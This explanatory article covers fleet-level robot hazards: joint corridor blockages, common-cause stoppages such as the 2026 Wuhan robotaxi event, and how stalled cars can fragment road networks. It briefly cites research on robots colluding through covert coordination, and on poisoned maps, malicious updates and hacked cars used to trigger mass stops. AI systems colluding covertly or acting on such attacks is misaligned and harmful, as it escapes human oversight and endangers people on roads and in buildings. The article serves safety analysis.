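# Fleet-level hazards that per-robot safety limits cannot see

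## What a robot's own safety limits check, and what they leave out

A robot that moves among people has limits on its speed, its contact force, how close it may come to a person, and the area it may move in. These limits form its safety envelope, which the robot enforces on itself whatever its task. The envelope covers only that robot, but companies run robots in fleets, which are groups that share an operator, software, a map, a control service or a site. A fleet-level hazard is a possible harm that depends on the joint state of many robots and can arise while every one of them stays within its envelope. For example, five delivery robots can each stop correctly and together block a fire exit.

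Most of the recorded cases involve robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers without a driver, because they work on public streets in large numbers and some regulators make their operators report stoppages. There are far fewer recorded cases for warehouse carriers, hospital delivery robots and humanoids, so the argument about them relies on calculation and on analogy with robotaxis.

### How a safety envelope works

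*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) defines physical safety as keeping out of an unsafe subset of the physical states of the robot and its environment. For a car, that subset contains every state in which it touches a pedestrian, and for a robot arm, every state in which it presses too hard on a worker's hand.

A robot needs measurements to stay out of the unsafe subset. Laser scanners and cameras give the distance to the nearest obstacle, wheel sensors give speed, force sensors or motor currents give the strength of a contact, and a position estimate on a stored map shows whether the robot is still inside its permitted area. The robot compares these readings with limits, many of which come from standards. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots with learned control, distinguishes an older tradition, which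 includes the industrial-robot standard ISO 10218 and guards against hardware faults and software errors, from the later ISO/TS 15066, which covers robots that share a workspace with people and tabulates how much force, pressure and energy a human body can bear. The limits can be quite fine, as in *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), which describes a controller for a humanoid that hugs people and helps them up from a chair, with a force threshold adjustable between 5 and 15 newtons.

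One common way to enforce such a limit is a control barrier function, a formula that turns the remaining margin into a bound on motion. Take a robot that must stay at least 0.5 m from a person who stands still. Let h be the measured distance minus 0.5 m, so that the state is safe as long as h ≥ 0. The rule then lets h shrink only at a rate proportional to its own size:

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

With α set at 1 per second, a robot 2 m from the person has h = 1.5 m and may approach at up to 1.5 m per second. At 0.8 m it may approach at up to 0.3 m per second, and at 0.5 m it may not approach at all. The margin h can shrink towards zero but never fall below it. A small program called a safety filter applies the rule many times a second, replacing the motion that the task software requests with the nearest motion that the rule permits. Feng and colleagues describe the wider pattern as runtime assurance,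 in which a monitor checks a complicated, unverified controller and replaces its unsafe commands. The filter is dependable because it needs no information about the purpose of the trip.

The filter also has to run on the robot. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a humanoid whose joint controllers run at kilohertz rates, far faster than a wireless link can reliably deliver. They call the protection that remains without a network the per-robot safety floor. It includes onboard balance, bounded contact forces, safety filters and a way of falling that limits damage. When the robot cannot continue, it comes to a safe stop, which road-vehicle standards call a minimal risk condition.

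### What the fleet manager does instead

A second piece of software, the fleet manager, assigns tasks, routes and charging times to the whole fleet. *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (VDA 5050, 2026), a voluntary specification from the German car industry association VDA, divides the work between the fleet manager and the robots for driverless carriers in factories and warehouses. The fleet manager, which the specification calls fleet control, hands out orders, calculates routes for carriers that follow fixed lines, schedules charging, directs traffic, and communicates with doors and lifts. It also detects and resolves deadlocks, in which each robot waits for another and none can move. Each robot finds its own position, follows its route, carries out its actions and reports its status.

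Fleet control holds the full map of points and connections, including the rules about which robot may use which connection. It does not send those rules to the robots. Each robot receives an order that lists only the stretch it should travel. The latest version, 3.0.0 of March 2026, adds a way for freely navigating robots to share planned paths, but only fleet control still holds the state of the whole fleet, and it is outside every robot's safety envelope.

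VDA 5050, the specification for messages between fleet control and mobile robots, expressly sets no safety requirements and is not meant to be used as a safety standard. It also leaves out methods for routing, priority and deadlock resolution, so fleet control must resolve blockages, but the specification does not define how, how fast or how reliably. That is reasonable for a document about message formats, but a site where every robot has certified safety limits and the fleet manager uses the standard protocol may still have no component responsible for keeping the corridors clear. A lost connection makes this worse, because a disconnected robot keeps its order and travels on to the last point that fleet control released to it. If ten robots lose the network together, each will finish a movement that made sense before the loss.

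### Why many individual conditions do not add up to a joint one

In a fleet of N robots, xᵢ is the state of robot i, such as its position and speed, and oᵢ is the set of objects it measures nearby. The robot's safety envelope is a condition cᵢ(xᵢ, oᵢ) ≥ 0. A fleet-level hazard is the failure of a condition on the whole fleet, g(x₁, …, x_N, e) ≥ 0, where e is the shared surroundings, such as the walls, exits and power supply. All N robots can satisfy their own conditions while the fleet condition fails.

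Two robots can each stay within their own safety limits and together block a hospital corridor. The corridor is 2.4 m wide, and staff need 1.2 m of it clear to get a bed through. The carriers are 0.8 m wide and keep close to the wall on their right, so a single carrier that stops leaves 1.6 m clear. If two carriers travelling in opposite directions stop as they pass, they leave only 0.8 m between them, and the bed does not fit. Neither carrier has touched anyone, exceeded a speed limit or left its permitted area. A rule requiring each carrier to leave 1.2 m between itself and the far wall would not have prevented this, because each is still 1.6 m from that wall.

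The clear width at any point s along the corridor is

w(s) = 2.4 − 0.8 × (number of stopped carriers beside point s)

and the joint condition is that w(s) never falls below 1.2. Suppose that each carrier is 1 m long. The condition then fails when the positions p₁ and p₂ of the two stopped carriers lie less than 1 m apart. (A real bed needs room to weave between them, so the true distance is larger.) The hazard depends on the difference p₁ − p₂, and no test on p₁ alone can detect a difference. Drawn on a chart with p₁ on one axis and p₂ on the other, the forbidden combinations form a diagonal band. Rules that say "carrier 1 may stop anywhere in this set, carrier 2 anywhere in that set" permit a rectangle of combinations, and a rectangle misses the band only if the two sets keep at least 1 m apart everywhere. In practice each carrier would get its own stretch of corridor, which is one way of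 splitting a joint limit into individual shares, and an expensive one, because carriers have to pass each other to do their work.

Two carriers that pass each other at walking pace block the corridor for about a second, which is not a problem. The hazard starts when both stop there and stay. A fire alarm that halts every carrier in the building would cause this just when people need the corridor's full width to get out.

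Severity scales that apply to one robot at a time are poorly suited to this kind of hazard. Feng and colleagues grade incidents from S1, a data anomaly with no physical effect, to S5, death or comparable harm. Unintended motion that stays inside the envelope and does no damage is S3, and a breach of the envelope is S4. The carriers in the corridor make no unintended motion, so individually they reach S2 at most, a recoverable disruption of the task. An evaluator grading the whole corridor would have to consider another S4 criterion, an imminent risk of physical harm that calls for intervention, and with a patient in the bed could well apply it.

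### Four routes to joint harm

Robots can jointly cause harm through addition, common cause, interaction or composition. The distinction matters because a remedy for one may have no effect on another.

Robots that each stay within their own limits can still create a hazard when their small contributions add up to exceed a shared limit. For example, they can together block a corridor, overload a floor or draw too much electric current.

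In a common-cause failure, one event or defect affects many robots, and they all respond in the same way at the same time. The cause may be a lost network connection, a wrong entry in a shared map, or a software version that misreads a particular traffic signal. The standard example is a stoppage of robotaxis in Wuhan, which the next section covers.

Interaction means that the robots respond to one another. For example, if four carriers reach a crossing together and each yields to the one on its right, all four wait forever. Physical contact can couple robots even more tightly. Nguyen and colleagues describe an analysis of two humanoids carrying one object. When the leader set off at 0.1 m per second, the 54 kg follower had to take its next step within about 0.72 seconds. In simulation the follower began to walk after about 1.3 seconds, and the leader fell. This is not strictly a fleet-level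 hazard, because a fall breaks the leader's own safety limits, but it shows how one robot's delayed reaction can make another fail.

Hazards that arise from composition are harder to spot, since each step is harmless in kind as well as in size. Sinha and colleagues mention a robot told to clean a kitchen, which must understand that it should not mix bleach with ammonia, which together give off a toxic gas. If two robots share the job instead, one using a bleach-based cleaner on the sink and the other an ammonia-based cleaner on the glass, the gas forms in the room even though neither robot mixes the cleaners.

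Fleet-level hazards can have more than one cause. For example, two carriers may end up side by side in a corridor by chance, and then an alarm or a network loss makes both stop there.

### Eight hundred robots and a one per cent chance

The average rate of stops, which operators most naturally quote, does not show whether the stops share a common cause. In a fleet of 800 robots, for example, each might have a 1% chance on a given day of making a safe stop from which it cannot restart by itself.

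If the stops are independent, the number of stopped robots follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 800 × 0.01 = 8 and a standard deviation of √(800 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 2.8. Most days have between 5 and 11 stops. The probability of more than 20 in a day is below one in ten thousand, so an operator who can retrieve 20 robots a day would almost always be able to retrieve them all.

If a single trigger governs all 800 robots, each robot still stops on 1% of days, so the mean is still 8 stops a day. But all 800 stop together on one day in 100, and none stop on the other 99. The standard deviation is about 80.

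Robot failures are usually neither fully independent nor fully shared. The beta-factor model, a simple reliability engineering tool from 1975, handles this by dividing a component's failure probability Q into two parts. A fraction β comes from a cause shared by the whole group, and the rest, (1 − β)Q, comes from causes that affect each component separately. According to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a manual page for reliability software, the central assumption is that every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs. With Q = 1% a day and β = 0.1, there is a 0.1% chance each day that all 800 robots stop together, and each robot has a 0.9% chance of stopping by itself.

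| Assumption | Mean stops per day | Stops on an ordinary day | Standard deviation | Chance that all 800 stop on a given day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent stops | 8 | about 8 | about 3 | effectively zero |
| Beta factor of 0.1 | 8 | about 7 | about 25 | 0.1% |
| One trigger for all | 8 | 0 | about 80 | 1% |

The middle row should worry an operator most because it is so hard to tell from the first. On an ordinary day, seven robots stop instead of eight. A year of service yields 292,000 robot-days, enough to estimate the rate of individual stops very precisely, but only 365 chances to observe the shared trigger, and the fleet has a 69% chance of never seeing it in that year. Doubling the fleet would double the evidence about individual stops but add none about the trigger, which affects the whole fleet at once. A good record over millions of kilometres therefore gives an operator a lot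 of information about each vehicle's envelope and rather little about the fleet's worst day.

The model comes from work on safety systems in which engineers duplicated units so that one could take over from another. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain that a shared cause undermines this duplication, and they trace the first guidance on modelling it to the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, uses the term common-cause component group for parts with a high potential to fail from the same cause, usually because they have similar missions, manufacturers, maintenance or environments. Robots in a fleet tend to match on all four. They often also share a map, a software version and a control service, so it is hard to justify treating the fleet as 800 independent machines without evidence.

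The beta-factor model, borrowed from nuclear engineering, fits robot fleets imperfectly. Nuclear engineers worry about losing every pump in a small group when any one would have been enough, whereas the harm from stopped robots grows with their number and depends on where they stop. A trigger may also affect only part of a fleet. A failed mobile-network cell may halt the 60 cars in one district, but the beta-factor model cannot represent this case because it allows only one robot or all of them to fail. The alpha-factor model assigns a separate probability to each number of simultaneous failures, but it needs data on how often 2, 5 or 60 units fail together, and for most robot fleets nobody outside the operator has such data. The word "failure" is also misleading, because a robot that stops when it loses its network is doing what its designers intended. A search for faulty units afterwards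 may therefore find none.

### How recent robot-safety research treats the matter

*A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) separates deterministic harm from emergent harm. Deterministic harm has a traceable chain of cause and effect, as when an overheated brake fails to stop a robot in time, and engineers can usually reproduce it and test for it in advance. Emergent harm arises from complex, nonlinear interactions in a system that operates at scale or in an uncontrolled environment, and it can occur even when each robot works as its designers intended. The paper's examples are warehouse robots that block each other, delivery robots that change how pedestrians move through a city, and farm robots that raise yields but reduce soil biodiversity.

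Emergent harm is a sound idea, but the category does not quite fit every fleet-level hazard. Odinokov and Yavorskiy hold that such harm is far harder to predict with traditional techniques and calls for methods that learn from data, particularly simulated scenes. They suggest generating thousands of warehouse layouts and training a model to recognise the signs of an approaching deadlock. This is a reasonable plan for hazards of interaction, and perhaps of composition. The hospital corridor does not need it, because the chain of cause and effect is short and linear, and anyone with a tape measure can predict the harm. Many fleet-level hazards are predictable in the same way, and people overlook them because nobody is assigned to add up the robots' combined effects, which is an easier problem to solve. The method for emergent harm also remains a proposal, since the paper's worked example concerns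 a single humanoid in a kindergarten that must place objects at least 10 cm from the edge of a table.

Other recent work approaches fleets through security or misaligned goals. Feng and colleagues call for research on how local failures become collective ones, giving as examples a poisoned map, a compromised robot and a malicious update that could set off synchronised unsafe behaviour. In the terms used above, these are common-cause failures started by an attacker. Feng and colleagues also note that the same update channel can carry corrupted packages, incompatible versions and configuration errors. Sinha and colleagues expect thousands of general-purpose robots in homes and city infrastructure, and the danger they discuss for robots acting together is collusion, meaning covert coordination between machines. Their taxonomy does not include harm that robots cause together while each follows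 its rules.

Nguyen and colleagues come closest to covering fleet-level hazards. Beyond the safety floor for each robot, they identify three risks that a network adds. Staleness is the use of information that no longer matches the physical situation. Correlation arises when robots depend on the same communication or coordination process, so that several can hold outdated information at once. Propagation is the spread of an error or an attack from one robot to others. They conclude that most studies pay little attention to safety across the fleet, and their comparison of earlier surveys supports this. Of sixteen entries, only one receives their mark for full coverage of safety or security at network scale, and nine receive none. But all three risks concern information that is late, shared or wrong. They don't cover cases like the corridor, where the bed doesn't fit even if each carrier has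 perfect information about itself and its surroundings.

A gap in the research literature does not prove a gap in practice. Warehouse planners have long dealt with traffic jams, and VDA lists deadlocks among the things a fleet manager must handle. But operators pursue good traffic management for throughput, and nobody is required to guarantee it.

### Could a robot's envelope include its neighbours?

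An engineer may object that the corridor problem comes from a badly chosen envelope. Mathematically, cᵢ can depend on more than the robot's own body. Sinha and colleagues' definition counts neighbouring robots as part of the environment, and a carrier with a laser scanner can measure the free width beside it, whatever takes up the rest. The carrier could therefore also have a rule never to stop where doing so would leave less than 1.2 m of free width. If one carrier had already stopped, a second would measure the narrow gap and wait further back.

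A robot's own limits can cover some useful joint conditions, such as the width of a passage, the spacing between machines, the number of robots in a lift, and the order in which robots go through a crossing. The robot must be able to sense the relevant quantity or receive it in timely messages. At least one robot must still be free to act when the condition is about to be violated. The rule must also treat the robots differently, for example by priority, because two carriers that both back away to make room may meet again ten metres on.

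Some experiments suggest that robots following local rules can coordinate well. Nguyen and colleagues describe a learned controller, trained with only two humanoids, that let teams of up to ten carry an object together in simulation without any direct communication. It also worked on two physical robots. However, the robots received the state of the carried object from an outside source, so they were not relying on their own sensors alone.

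Central control achieves more, because a controller that handles the whole group can treat a joint condition as an ordinary constraint. *Per-Agent-Safe Navigation of Globally Driven Robot Collectives via Affine Field Design* (2026) describes a group of robots that all respond to one broadcast signal. A single optimisation chooses the signal at each step, with the distance to the walls and the size of the group as hard constraints. In simulation, the group compressed itself to pass through corridors narrower than its normal width, and the narrowest passable corridor was within three per cent of the preregistered value. This supports the objection less than it may appear to, because the joint condition now belongs to the group's controller and not to any robot's own envelope.

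The wider envelope fails when the relevant quantity is out of sensor range. A delivery robot's scanners cannot measure the current in the building's supply cable, the number of other vehicles bound for the same stadium, or the length of the queue for a human helper. The robot could receive these totals over a network, but the envelope would then depend on that network, and the minimum safety limits were supposed to work without one. Hazards from combined actions are also hard to check, because they may depend on what another robot did an hour ago in a room that has since emptied. A second cleaning robot, for example, would need a record of the chemicals the first one used.

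The wider rule also fails when two carriers lose their connection at the same instant, because neither stops first. Before every metre of travel, each carrier would have to check whether stopping there, together with a stop by its neighbour, would close the corridor, and then avoid passing the neighbour at all. That would be safe, but it would bring deliveries in a busy hospital close to a standstill.

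The hardest limitation to fix is that most safety envelopes use stopping as the last response to every violation. A wheeled robot at rest meets its speed limit, keeps its distance as well as it can, and doesn't press on anyone. But when the stopped robots are themselves the obstruction, the envelope provides no further action. A rule against stopping in narrow places doesn't solve this, because a robot with a failed brake sensor has to stop where it is.

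## Robots that stop for safety and block roads

Stopping is the usual fallback because it requires little of a machine that may already be faulty. To brake in its lane, a robotaxi needs working brakes and a short stretch of road that its sensors have already checked. To pull over, it also needs steering, a view of the traffic beside and behind it, a reliable position on the map and an empty space at the roadside. After a sensor fault or a software crash, it may lack several of these. A stopped car also adds no kinetic energy to a collision.

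A stopped car is a danger on a fast road. A lorry travelling at 80 km/h has a closing speed of 80 km/h with a stationary car, but only 20 km/h with a car moving ahead of it at 60 km/h. Crash energy grows with the square of the closing speed, so hitting the stationary car releases sixteen times as much energy. Where a vehicle stops therefore matters even when only one stops.

### What the standards require of a safe stop

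SAE J3016, published by the engineering society SAE International, is the main reference for road vehicles and sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. It defines the minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At level 3, a person in the vehicle must be ready to take over when the system requests it. At level 4, which robotaxi companies claim for their cars, the system must be able to reach the minimal risk condition without that person's help. J3016 accepts a stop in the car's current path as well as a manoeuvre out of traffic, so a robotaxi stopped in the middle lane of a ring road can meet the definition. The definition applies to each vehicle separately and does not limit how many may stop together.

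China has drafted a stricter rule. According to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, the drafters of a mandatory national standard finished their text for approval on 16 June 2026. Under the draft, when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the driving system must respond reasonably using its onboard equipment and may not leave the problem to remote staff. This duty, too, applies to each driving system separately.

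### From one stopped car to a blocked junction

Suppose a two-lane, one-way street carries 1,200 cars an hour towards a junction, and a robotaxi stops in one lane near the far end of a 200 m block. Drivers merge into the other lane, which lets 800 cars an hour through, so the queue grows by 400 cars an hour, or nearly seven a minute. At 7 m per car, the block holds about 57 cars across both lanes and fills in less than nine minutes. The queue then extends into the junction behind and blocks the cross traffic too. If two robotaxis stop side by side, nothing gets through and the block fills in about three minutes.

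When traffic fills a block, drivers have no room to move aside for an ambulance, which must take another street if one is open. One stopped car rarely blocks both streets, but a hundred stopped cars also block some of the detours and some of the roads that recovery crews need. Suppose an operator has ten recovery drivers and each needs half an hour per car. A single stranded car waits at most half an hour, but the last of a hundred waits five hours, or longer if the crews are stuck in the same traffic.

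### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The largest well-documented case involves Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Police in Wuhan began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026 that its cars were standing in the middle of roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Traffic police, transport officials and company staff went out to clear them. A traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more in a video that Reuters cites in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, while 凤凰网科技 later gave a range of about 80 to 100 and placed them on main roads that included the second and third ring roads. Some stood in middle lanes with traffic passing on both sides, and others at junctions with their hazard lights on, as described in The Next Web's *More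 than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in the city, so roughly one in ten stopped. (Nobody has published how many were on the road that evening.)

*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes an account from a passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. A trip of about 20 minutes took nearly two hours. His calls to customer service went unanswered, and after half an hour a recorded message in the car cited a "network issue". He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* relays an interview with a Mr Lu, apparently the same man, who described heavy lorries speeding past on both sides. His car eventually drove itself to the shoulder, but he still did not dare to get out because he did not know where he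 could walk to. He left at around 11 p.m., when police and an Apollo Go driver arrived.

Another passenger, a Ms Zhou, was also on an elevated road. She got out with the help of a passing police officer and still had to pay her fare. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes a third passenger, whose screen promised help in five minutes. After ten, he pressed the emergency button, reached an agent within seconds, accepted a refund and walked away. The stop was a minor nuisance for him but left the other two stuck on an elevated road. The difference came from the road and from how quickly passengers could get help, which a car's speed and distance limits don't cover.

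The police said that nobody was injured, and no outlet has contradicted them. Wang mentions videos of robotaxis that other vehicles had hit from behind, and 凤凰网科技 reported several such crashes, but the Spanish news agency EFE, in Infobae's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026), reported that there were no accidents. Some minor collisions seem likely, since the videos are hard to explain otherwise, but their number is unknown.

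### What is known about the cause

The official explanation is still the one in the police bulletin of 1 April, which gave a preliminary judgement of "system failure" and said the investigation was continuing. The next day an official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised that the findings would be public. In late July, when Chinese regulators had begun to lift a freeze on new robotaxi permits, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause, according to *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. By then the service had been off Wuhan's streets for almost four months. It returned to a few outer districts in August, and in September FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not explained the fault or the repair.

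Only the press and outside experts have given more specific explanations, and they offer two. The first is a lost connection. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. This fits what customer service told passengers. In July 凤凰网科技 stated as fact, without naming a source, that the cars had lost their link to the cloud and that this had triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping in place. In the days after the event, an unnamed industry insider gave a similar explanation, saying that a safety self-check had stopped the cars and that the protection had therefore worked as intended.

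The second explanation is that Baidu engineers, without authorisation, ordered moving cars to stop where they were in order to collect data. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, a Taiwanese report that draws on Nikkei Asia and Reuters, attributes this finding to a preliminary investigation. According to the report, a final account was due by the end of May. No official has confirmed the finding.

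Both explanations involve a common cause that could have stopped a tenth of the fleet and spared the rest, for example if one server had failed or if the engineers had sent the order to only one group of cars. Lu's car could have moved to the shoulder later because the link was restored or because the command was cancelled. The two explanations call for different remedies. If the link failed, better onboard behaviour would have helped, and the Chinese draft standard requires it. If engineers sent the order over a working link, the draft's rule on failed communication would not have applied, and the missing protection was a check on who may stop a hundred cars at once.

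### When stalled cars cut a city into pieces

*Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019, Physical Review E) calculates how many cars a cyberattack would have to disable at the same moment to do more than cause jams. The mathematics requires only that the cars stop suddenly and stay where they are, so the cause of the stop matters little.

The team first simulated a three-lane road with standard models of how drivers follow one another and change lanes. After 100 seconds of simulated driving, they stopped a random share of the cars. Traffic stopped completely in about 85% of the runs, and in the rest it fell to around 400 vehicles per hour per lane. The 85% reflects the range of cases they chose, which went as far as stopping every car, so it is not the chance that a real incident would close a road. The outcome depended on the density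 of stopped cars and hardly at all on how many others were driving. This suggested percolation, in which separate obstacles happen to line up across the whole road. Such a blockage exists as soon as the cars stop, unlike a queue, which builds up over minutes and depends on traffic.

The probability follows from simple geometry. Take two lanes of length L with one stopped car in each, at random positions. A third car cannot weave between them if their centres lie less than s = 14 m apart, which is twice the 7 m that a car occupies in dense traffic. The chance of that is (s/L) × (2 − s/L). A road with ℓ lanes is closed when the stopped cars in every pair of neighbouring lanes lie this close, so the chance for one such set of cars is that expression to the power ℓ − 1. With ρ stopped cars per kilometre in each lane there are about (Lρ)^ℓ sets to consider, and the probability that at least one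 of them closes the road is

P = 1 − [1 − ((s/L) × (2 − s/L))^(ℓ−1)]^((Lρ)^ℓ)

For a two-lane road 1 km long with six stopped cars per lane, this gives 64%. A third lane lowers it to about 15%. The formula closely matched the simulations. It also matched when the team took recorded positions of real drivers and picked random cars to stop.

Vivek and colleagues then modelled closures on a map of Manhattan. For a given density of stopped cars, they closed each street at random with its own probability P and checked which junctions could still reach one another. Up to about 10 stopped cars per kilometre per lane, only small pockets broke off. At about 13, the network split into pieces of comparable size, and above 20 almost every road was closed. Access to hospitals and fire stations collapsed at the same point, even though they are spread well across the island.

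Thirteen cars per kilometre per lane is about 10% of what Manhattan's streets can hold, or around 30% of the cars on them at intermediate traffic levels. Fewer would be enough to stop emergency vehicles getting through. Georgia Tech's *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019), the university's summary of the work, gives that threshold as 10% of cars in the rush hour and 20% at intermediate times. The team thinks cities without a regular grid, such as Boston or Atlanta, might do worse.

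A grid of four streets shows why the change is so sudden. The streets form a square, with a fire station at one corner and a fire at the opposite one, so the engine has two routes of two streets each. Each street is 200 m long and has two lanes. With one stopped car per lane, eight in all, each street is closed with probability 13.5%. A route is open with probability 0.865 × 0.865, or about 75%, and both routes are closed about 6% of the time. With two stopped cars per lane, sixteen in all, each street is closed with probability 44%, and both routes are closed 47% of the time. Doubling the number of cars makes the engine more than seven times as likely to be cut off. If the streets have one lane each, two stopped cars cut the engine off if they are on different routes, which happens half the time if their positions are random.

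Some of the model's assumptions overstate the disruption and others understate it. The model places stopped cars evenly at random, with equal numbers in each lane, and assumes nobody tows them away. It ignores blockages inside junctions, which the team estimated would affect about one junction in all of Manhattan. That estimate holds for random positions, but robotaxis may stop at junctions more often than chance would predict, as some did in Wuhan, and one car stopped in a junction can hinder traffic on every street that meets there. The formula also leaves out the queues that build up later. Vivek, Yanni and colleagues found in *Cascading dynamic slowdowns around hacked vehicles* that blockages spread to neighbouring streets over time, so even a low share of stopped cars eventually causes serious gridlock.

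Wuhan's 100 stopped cars were far below the threshold. FintecDaily gives the service area there as 3,000 square kilometres. Even if each square kilometre held only 1 km of traffic lane, which is far too low for a city, 100 cars would amount to 0.03 per kilometre per lane, about 1/400 of Manhattan's threshold. No present robotaxi fleet is likely to split a whole city's road network by stopping, but a neighbourhood is more vulnerable. In one of the Manhattan runs, 2,500 stopped cars left the island as a whole well connected but closed over 70% of the roads in the district just south of Central Park. Robotaxis also gather where the passengers are, which raises the local density far above the average. Even a hundred simultaneous obstacles is unusual, since the New York City accident records that Vivek and colleagues checked show at most about 30 accidents at any one moment.

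The paper proposes dividing the cars among separate communication networks. If 20 networks each served 5% of the connected cars, an attack on any one network would have a less than 10% chance of fragmenting the city. This division would also limit the effects of a mistaken command or a failed server.

### Emergency crews

Single robotaxis already get in the way of emergency crews often enough that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has intervened. On 8 July 2026 its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to every developer of driverless cars that the agency had found, over several months, "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The letter gives no count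 and names no company, so it is evidence that the pattern exists but not of how common it is.

NHTSA classed the inability to detect and handle such scenes as a "functional insufficiency", a safety engineering term for a system that works as built but not well enough for its surroundings. It rejected the argument that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. It told developers to focus their resources on the problem immediately and to present their solutions in meetings it would schedule by the end of July. It reminded them of its enforcement powers but set no performance threshold, test or deadline for the repair.

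Most of the problems the letter describes are faults in an individual car's perception, and a better-trained car would not drive through a line of flares. They affect the whole fleet because every car with the same software misreads the same flares. A fix that works for one car can also create a new hazard when several cars use it. Suppose developers teach each robotaxi to stop 50 m short of flashing lights and wait. The first car leaves enough room, then five more arrive over the next ten minutes and stop behind or beside it. Each keeps the proper distance, but they fill the approach road and block the second ambulance. To prevent this, each car would need a way to turn back early, and whatever dispatches the cars would have to stop sending them down that road.

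### Would a better stop be enough?

*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, proposes a minimum standard for the safe stop. Smith wrote it after the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when Waymo's robotaxis stood in junctions and traffic lanes. For four years he has pushed for SAE's J3016 standard to set minimum requirements for a "minimal risk condition", so that not every stop would qualify. His test is what a car does while it waits for remote assistance. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a real minimal risk condition, it belongs at level 4. If it merely pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not, level 3 is arguably the right label. That would matter commercially, because a level 3 vehicle needs a person ready to take over and an empty robotaxi has none.

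The proposal would have addressed much of what went wrong in Wuhan. Zhu similarly said that the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. A car on the shoulder of a ring road is much less likely to be hit than one in the middle lane, and it doesn't block traffic. A hundred cars need only 700 m of kerb, spread across a large city. For a stoppage like that one, improving how each car stops may well solve most of the problem.

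The floor works less well when the cars stand close together. After a concert, for example, a hundred robotaxis might stop in ten blocks of two-lane one-way streets, each 200 m long with a kerb on both sides, for a total of 4,000 m of kerb. If parked cars, hydrants, driveways and bus stops take up 90% of it, 400 m remain. In gaps of 20 m, each long enough for two cars, that leaves room for 40 of the hundred. The other 60 stay on the road at a density of 15 cars per kilometre per lane, which is above the level at which Manhattan's network breaks down. Without the floor, the density would be 25. If the cars stop at random positions, the formula predicts that 97% of the blocks would be closed without the floor and 73% with it.

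A stricter floor could require a car that finds no kerb space to stop in the right-hand lane. The left lane would then stay open, and none of the ten blocks would close immediately. This rule would be easy to adopt and is probably a good one. But it would still reduce ten two-lane streets to one lane each just as the concert audience is leaving, and in the earlier example the queue filled a block in under nine minutes with only one lane lost. The rule also doesn't help on streets that have only one lane.

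Cars with the same map and software will also tend to choose the same free space. Human drivers sort this out with a glance or a hand signal, but disconnected robotaxis would need a rule that works without messages. Each failed attempt to reach a space keeps a possibly faulty car moving for longer. A car that cannot locate itself or steer must stay where it is, whatever the standard requires, and a fault in a shared map could put the whole fleet in that state at once.

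A floor would also need to cover stop orders sent by the operator itself. If the unconfirmed account of the Wuhan cause is right, the cars obeyed an instruction to halt in place. The floor would help only if it overrode the operator's command, so that a remote stop order on a ring road meant "leave the traffic, then stop". Police and technicians sometimes need a car to stop immediately where it is, so the rule would need an exception, and anyone who could use that exception on a hundred cars at once could again leave them stopped in traffic.

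Beyond the floor, Smith and the legal scholar Matt Wansley have called for emergency planning that covers lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and recovery crews, and roads that the robotaxis block. Smith also noticed that some of the cars in San Francisco were blocking one another, so clearing the jam might require moving certain cars first. If four robotaxis are stopped nose to tail in one lane, only the front one can move. An operator that treats each car as independent and answers requests in order of arrival may work on the fourth car while it is still blocked.

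## Blocked exits and deadlocks inside buildings

A robot standing in a corridor is usually a minor nuisance, because people on foot can walk round an obstacle that would hold up a car. The obstruction matters far more when a fire alarm sends everyone to the same door at once.

### How much two stopped robots slow an evacuation

Fire engineers estimate how fast a crowd can leave by multiplying the clear width of an exit by a specific flow, the number of people who pass through each metre of width per second. Published values differ. The Dutch building decree assumes 135 people per metre in the one minute available for escape, or 2.25 per metre per second, whereas Dutch fire brigades allow at most 90, or 1.5, according to Daamen (2012). In slides on a computer model of evacuation, Thompson gives about 80 a minute, or 1.3 a second, for an ordinary office population, and says this matches British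 rules and the American code NFPA 101.

Suppose the 2.4 m hospital corridor from the first section ends in an exit of the same width, 400 people are ready to leave, and the fire brigades' figure of 1.5 holds. Two robots, each 0.8 m wide, have stopped at the exit.

| Position of the two robots | Clear width | People per second | Time for 400 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not in the way | 2.4 m | 3.6 | 111 s |
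| One behind the other, along the same wall | 1.6 m | 2.4 | 167 s |
| Side by side, against opposite walls | 0.8 m | 1.2 | 333 s |

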